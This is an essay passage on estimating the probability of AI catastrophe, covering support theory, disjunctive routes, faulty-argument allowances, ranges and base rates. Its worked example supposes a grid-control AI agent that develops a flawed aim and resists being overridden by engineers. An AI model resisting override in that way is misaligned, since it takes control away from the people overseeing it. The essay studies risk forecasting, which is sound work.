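Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. If s(H) is the strength of the evidence that a description H brings to mind, and s(A) is the same for its alternative A, then

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

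Suppose H has support 2 and A has support 8, so the judged probability of H is 2/10, or 20%. If someone lists the ways H could happen and its support rises to 4, the judged probability becomes 4/12, or 33%, even though the event is the same. If listing the ways A could happen instead doubles A's support to 16, the judged probability of H falls to 2/18, or 11%.

In one experiment, people estimated that 58% of American deaths come from natural causes. Others, who estimated the parts separately, gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

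Doctors do this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital physicians at Stanford to read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above", and the other half had three more diagnoses on their list. Physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Those with the long list gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although these covered the same possibilities. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

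A longer list may have reminded the physicians of illnesses they had overlooked. That doesn't explain the result of a second experiment, in which 52 physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the chance of one outcome for a man who had just had a heart attack.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
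| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes has to happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. All four estimates were also higher than the rates in the medical literature. When there were only two possibilities, surviving the stay or dying during it, medical students' estimates added up to 99%.

A detailed list can correct an estimate that left something out or inflate one that didn't, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend describing the alternatives at similar levels of detail. Someone who describes five ways for AI to disempower humanity should describe the ways people might prevent it just as carefully. Otherwise, people estimating the risk will compare specific scenarios, such as AI seizing the power grid, the banks or the laboratories, with a vague possibility that people cope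 somehow. This difference in detail may be why respondents gave higher answers to the AI Impacts question when it named loss of control.

### Adding up routes to disaster

Some people call the case for catastrophe disjunctive, meaning that there are many routes to it and any one would be enough. That can be a good reason for concern, but it can also be the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, where someone lists many routes, gives each a small-sounding probability and ends up with a large total.

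For two routes, the rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Leaving out the last term double-counts every future in which both happen. With more routes, the error can be much larger. Suppose someone lists eight routes to an AI catastrophe and gives each an 8% chance. The total risk depends on how the routes are related.

| Relation between the eight routes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
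| No two can happen together | 64% |
| They are independent | 49% |
| All need the same failure, which has a 20% chance | 20% |
| They all happen or none does | 8% |

In the third row, alignment methods fail badly in 20% of futures, and each route then has a 40% chance, independently of the others. That gives the right 8% for each route, but in most futures none of them is open:

0.20 × (1 − 0.6⁸) ≈ 20%

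The individual figures may also be too high. A person who wants to seem open-minded may be reluctant to give less than 8% to a route that took three paragraphs to describe. If the shared failure has only a 10% chance, and each route should therefore have been given 4%, the total drops to about 10%. The 18% risk from ten competing companies in the earlier example could likewise drop to as little as 2% if all ten used the same training method.

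Few people write out such a sum. More often they just say there are many ways for things to go wrong, which makes the overestimate harder to find.

Intuition can also make a risk look too small. Tversky and Kahneman warn that imagining scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two. Someone who has read one detailed takeover story could therefore overestimate the chance of that story and still underestimate the total chance of a takeover.

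### Allowing for a faulty argument

Even careful multiplication gives the right answer only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to allow for a mistake. If X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is not) × P(not sound)

They were mainly concerned with reassuring arguments, such as physicists' calculations that particle colliders are safe. A report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total comes to just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw isn't especially high. In a random sample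 of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though many were slips in rounding or copying.

The formula also applies to alarming arguments. Take one that gives a 30% chance of catastrophe if it is sound. Someone thinks it has a 60% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%:

0.30 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.18 + 0.004 = 18.4%

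Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an argument is sound by judging its theory, model and calculation separately. In the argument about AI, the theory might be instrumental convergence, the model might be Carlsmith's six premises, and the calculation is multiplying the premises' probabilities. If there is an 80% chance that the theory is good enough, a 75% chance that the model captures the problem given that theory, and near certainty about the arithmetic, the argument has about a 60% chance of being sound.

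The 1% is harder to justify because it requires estimating how likely a catastrophe would seem if we learned that the argument contained a serious mistake but not where the mistake was. The overall risk estimate depends heavily on this number.

| Risk if the argument is unsound | Total |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.4% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 38% |

Even if the argument is flawed, the risk from AI could still be high, because the flaw might be that the argument left out a route to catastrophe or underestimated how badly governments would respond. Two people can therefore agree about the argument and its chance of being wrong but still reach very different estimates of the risk, because they had different views of AI before they read it.

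Allowing for a mistake in the argument matters most when the estimate is extremely low. Thorstad's six answers multiply to about one in five million. A 1% chance of a serious mistake, with a 5% risk of catastrophe in that case, would raise the total to about 0.05%, still low but 2,500 times higher. Soares's 77% is far less sensitive. A 20% chance that his argument is unsound, with the same 5% risk in that case, would lower it to about 63%.

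An allowance for flaws in the argument is easy to make twice. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty presumably already reflected his doubts about the arguments for it. A further deduction should cover only doubts that the premises' probabilities leave out, such as a mistake in how the premises fit together. A second argument can reduce the need for the allowance, but only if it doesn't share the first one's weak points, and many arguments for AI risk rely on the same idea, instrumental convergence.

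### Ranges in place of single numbers

Nobody knows the exact probability of any of these steps, so it may seem more honest to use ranges. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses ranges to examine why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. In a simplified example, the paper multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2.

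Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each factor gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it is empty is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few very small factors are enough to make life extremely rare. The average number of civilisations is still 100, since the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. That average now combines nearly empty galaxies with very crowded ones.

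In 2022, *'Dissolving' AI Risk* applied the method to Carlsmith's premises. Bates, a health economist who posted the essay as Froolow, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. Their answers, combined in the usual ways, implied a risk of very roughly 10% to 50%. After turning the answers into ranges, Bates got a headline risk of 1.6% and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

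A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each step's true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are four equally likely worlds, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, so we probably live in a low-risk world. But out of 400 such worlds, 100 of each kind, the expected number of catastrophes is

1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100

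That is 25%, the same as the product of the two averages (0.5 × 0.5). Someone who doesn't know which world they live in should put the risk at 25%, even though the typical world is much safer.

The 1.6% comes from a different kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds, which would turn the 25% in this example into 12.5%. When a commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* asked what could justify averaging over possible worlds this way, another replied that it is a good default, with some exceptions, for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people. That may be right, but possible worlds are not forecasts from different people. The chance of catastrophe should be an ordinary average over the draws, as the 21% for an empty galaxy is.

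The method can also lose the correlation between answers about different premises. If it draws each answer separately, it can combine one respondent's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about disempowerment, even though people who worry about one tend to worry about the other. As with the choice between Lifland and Thorstad, that makes the risk look too small. Another commenter expected doubts about the six-step structure itself to raise the estimate substantially. But Bates later found that allowing alignment and catastrophe to occur in either order lowered the estimate by about a third, so an increase isn't certain.

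The ranges show how much someone could learn by finding out which kind of world we live in, but they don't show that the risk is 1.6%. Bates thinks the best early clue is whether people could stop an AI that already had substantial resources. The self-described experts in the survey gave people about a one-in-four chance of correcting a misbehaving AI, while the other respondents gave them about even odds. That question accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates.

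### When to distrust a long argument

Many skeptics in the 2023 collaboration distrusted arguments with many steps, whatever the subject. The formula for a faulty argument can test how far that distrust goes. Take a skeptic who gives the argument above only a 10% chance of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%:

0.30 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 0.90 ≈ 3.1%

This is about 26 times the skeptics' final median of 0.12%. To reach 0.12%, the skeptic would have to give the argument less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sound, or think that even a sound version implies a risk much lower than 30%. General distrust can explain why someone's estimate is below 30%, but an estimate as low as 0.12% also needs objections to particular steps.

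Length alone doesn't make an argument weak. Landing people on the Moon took thousands of steps, most of which engineers could test beforehand. Written arguments also run long partly because they include explanations and answers to misunderstandings, which don't all have to be true for the conclusion to hold. An argument cut to two sentences still depends on just as many claims, but leaves some of them unstated. The skeptics make a stronger objection when they point out that nobody has been able to test the later steps of the argument about AI.

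A base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, is the better guide when there are many such cases, conditions haven't changed much, and nobody has measured the individual steps. An investor who hears a founder's five-step plan to dominate a market should start with how often start-ups succeed. People tend to forget the base rate once they have a story. In an experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, participants who knew that 70% of a group were engineers put the chance that an unknown member was an engineer at 70%. When they read a personality sketch that said nothing useful about the person's job, they effectively ignored the 70%. A detailed account of an AI's escape could likewise make someone stop considering how rarely predictions of doom come true.

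With AI, the difficulty is choosing which past cases to compare it with. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(n + 2) after n cases without it. If the comparison is with 1,000 past inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, the chance for the next one is about 0.1%. If it is only with inventions that changed humanity's position as much as advanced AI would, and there were three of those, the chance is 20%. These figures are very close to the two camps' final medians in the collaboration. I chose the numbers of inventions for illustration, and nothing in the historical record shows which is right. The record is also less reassuring than it looks, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it.

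Parts of the argument are easier to compare with past events than the whole. Many cases show how quickly regulators respond to dangerous products, how often tests miss a serious fault, and how long companies keep using technology they know to be risky. None of these cases matches AI exactly, but they can show that an estimate for one step is out of line with experience.

The lack of good statistics isn't a reason to ignore the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on, had warned against launching it. When a decision can't wait, and doing nothing is one of the options, people have to use rough expert judgements, but they don't have to reduce them to one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes how little empirical evidence there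 is about AI catastrophe and recommends that policymakers use other ways of describing uncertainty as well.

### A procedure for estimating a chain

The following practices guard against both overestimating and underestimating the risk. It helps to write down a direct estimate of the final outcome's probability before assigning probabilities to the steps, because those numbers will influence any later guess.

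1. Condition each step. Imagine that the earlier steps have happened, ask why they happened, and only then estimate the next one.
2. Look for other routes to the same outcome, and add only the part that doesn't overlap with the routes already counted.
3. Restate the argument from the survival side. List what has to go right, estimate those things, and explain any mismatch.
4. Look for shared causes, such as a careless company, that would make several steps likely together.
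5. Allow for a faulty argument, using a fallback estimate that doesn't depend on it.
6. Compare the result with the direct estimate, and find out which step accounts for the difference.

In an invented example, a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a misaligned AI agent will cause a week-long power cut in a certain region within ten years. The main route has three steps. The grid operator gives an agent control of the network (50%), the agent develops a flawed aim that leads it to resist being overridden (20%), and the engineers fail to restore manual control within a week (5%). Multiplying these gives 0.5%. The forecaster's direct estimate is 1%.

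The 5% figure is for today's engineers, who run the grid by hand every day. Engineers who had left the work to an agent for years would be out of practice, and this agent would be working against them, so the forecaster raises the figure to 20%. The forecaster then considers three other routes, all involving agents at neighbouring companies, and gives each a 0.5% chance. All three require the same backup system to fail, so the forecaster adds 0.5 percentage points for them together rather than 1.5.

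The forecaster then estimates the chance that the agent's aims survive ten yearly upgrades. If each upgrade has a 97% chance of leaving them intact, there is a 26% chance that at least one goes wrong (1 − 0.97¹⁰), compared with the original 20%. The upgrades aren't fully independent, so the forecaster settles on 25%.

The operator's carelessness could affect every step. Suppose the operator is equally likely to be careless or careful, with these probabilities for the three steps:

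Careless: 70% × 40% × 30% = 8.4%

Careful: 30% × 10% × 10% = 0.3%

The average for each step is still 50%, 25% and 20%, but the chance of all three rises from 2.5% to 4.35%, the average of 8.4% and 0.3%. The forecaster then gives this way of describing the problem an 80% chance of being adequate, and puts the risk at 1% if it isn't.

| Stage of the procedure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| First guesses | 0.5% |
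| Condition each step | 2% |
| Add other routes | 2.5% |
| Restate from the survival side | 3% |
| Allow for shared causes | 4.9% |
| Allow for a faulty argument | 4.1% |

The final figure is four times the direct estimate. Most of the increase comes from the engineers' loss of practice and the operator's carelessness, so the forecaster should look into how often operators rehearse manual control and how this one has handled new equipment before, rather than average the two figures. If this operator rehearses every month, the estimate should fall a lot.

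A forecaster can still skew the result of this procedure. In the example, they could have lowered the figure by calling the operator careful, or raised it by finding less overlap between the routes. The procedure also can't supply the missing evidence about Carlsmith's later premises. And because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, no forecaster can build up a track record of predicting one.
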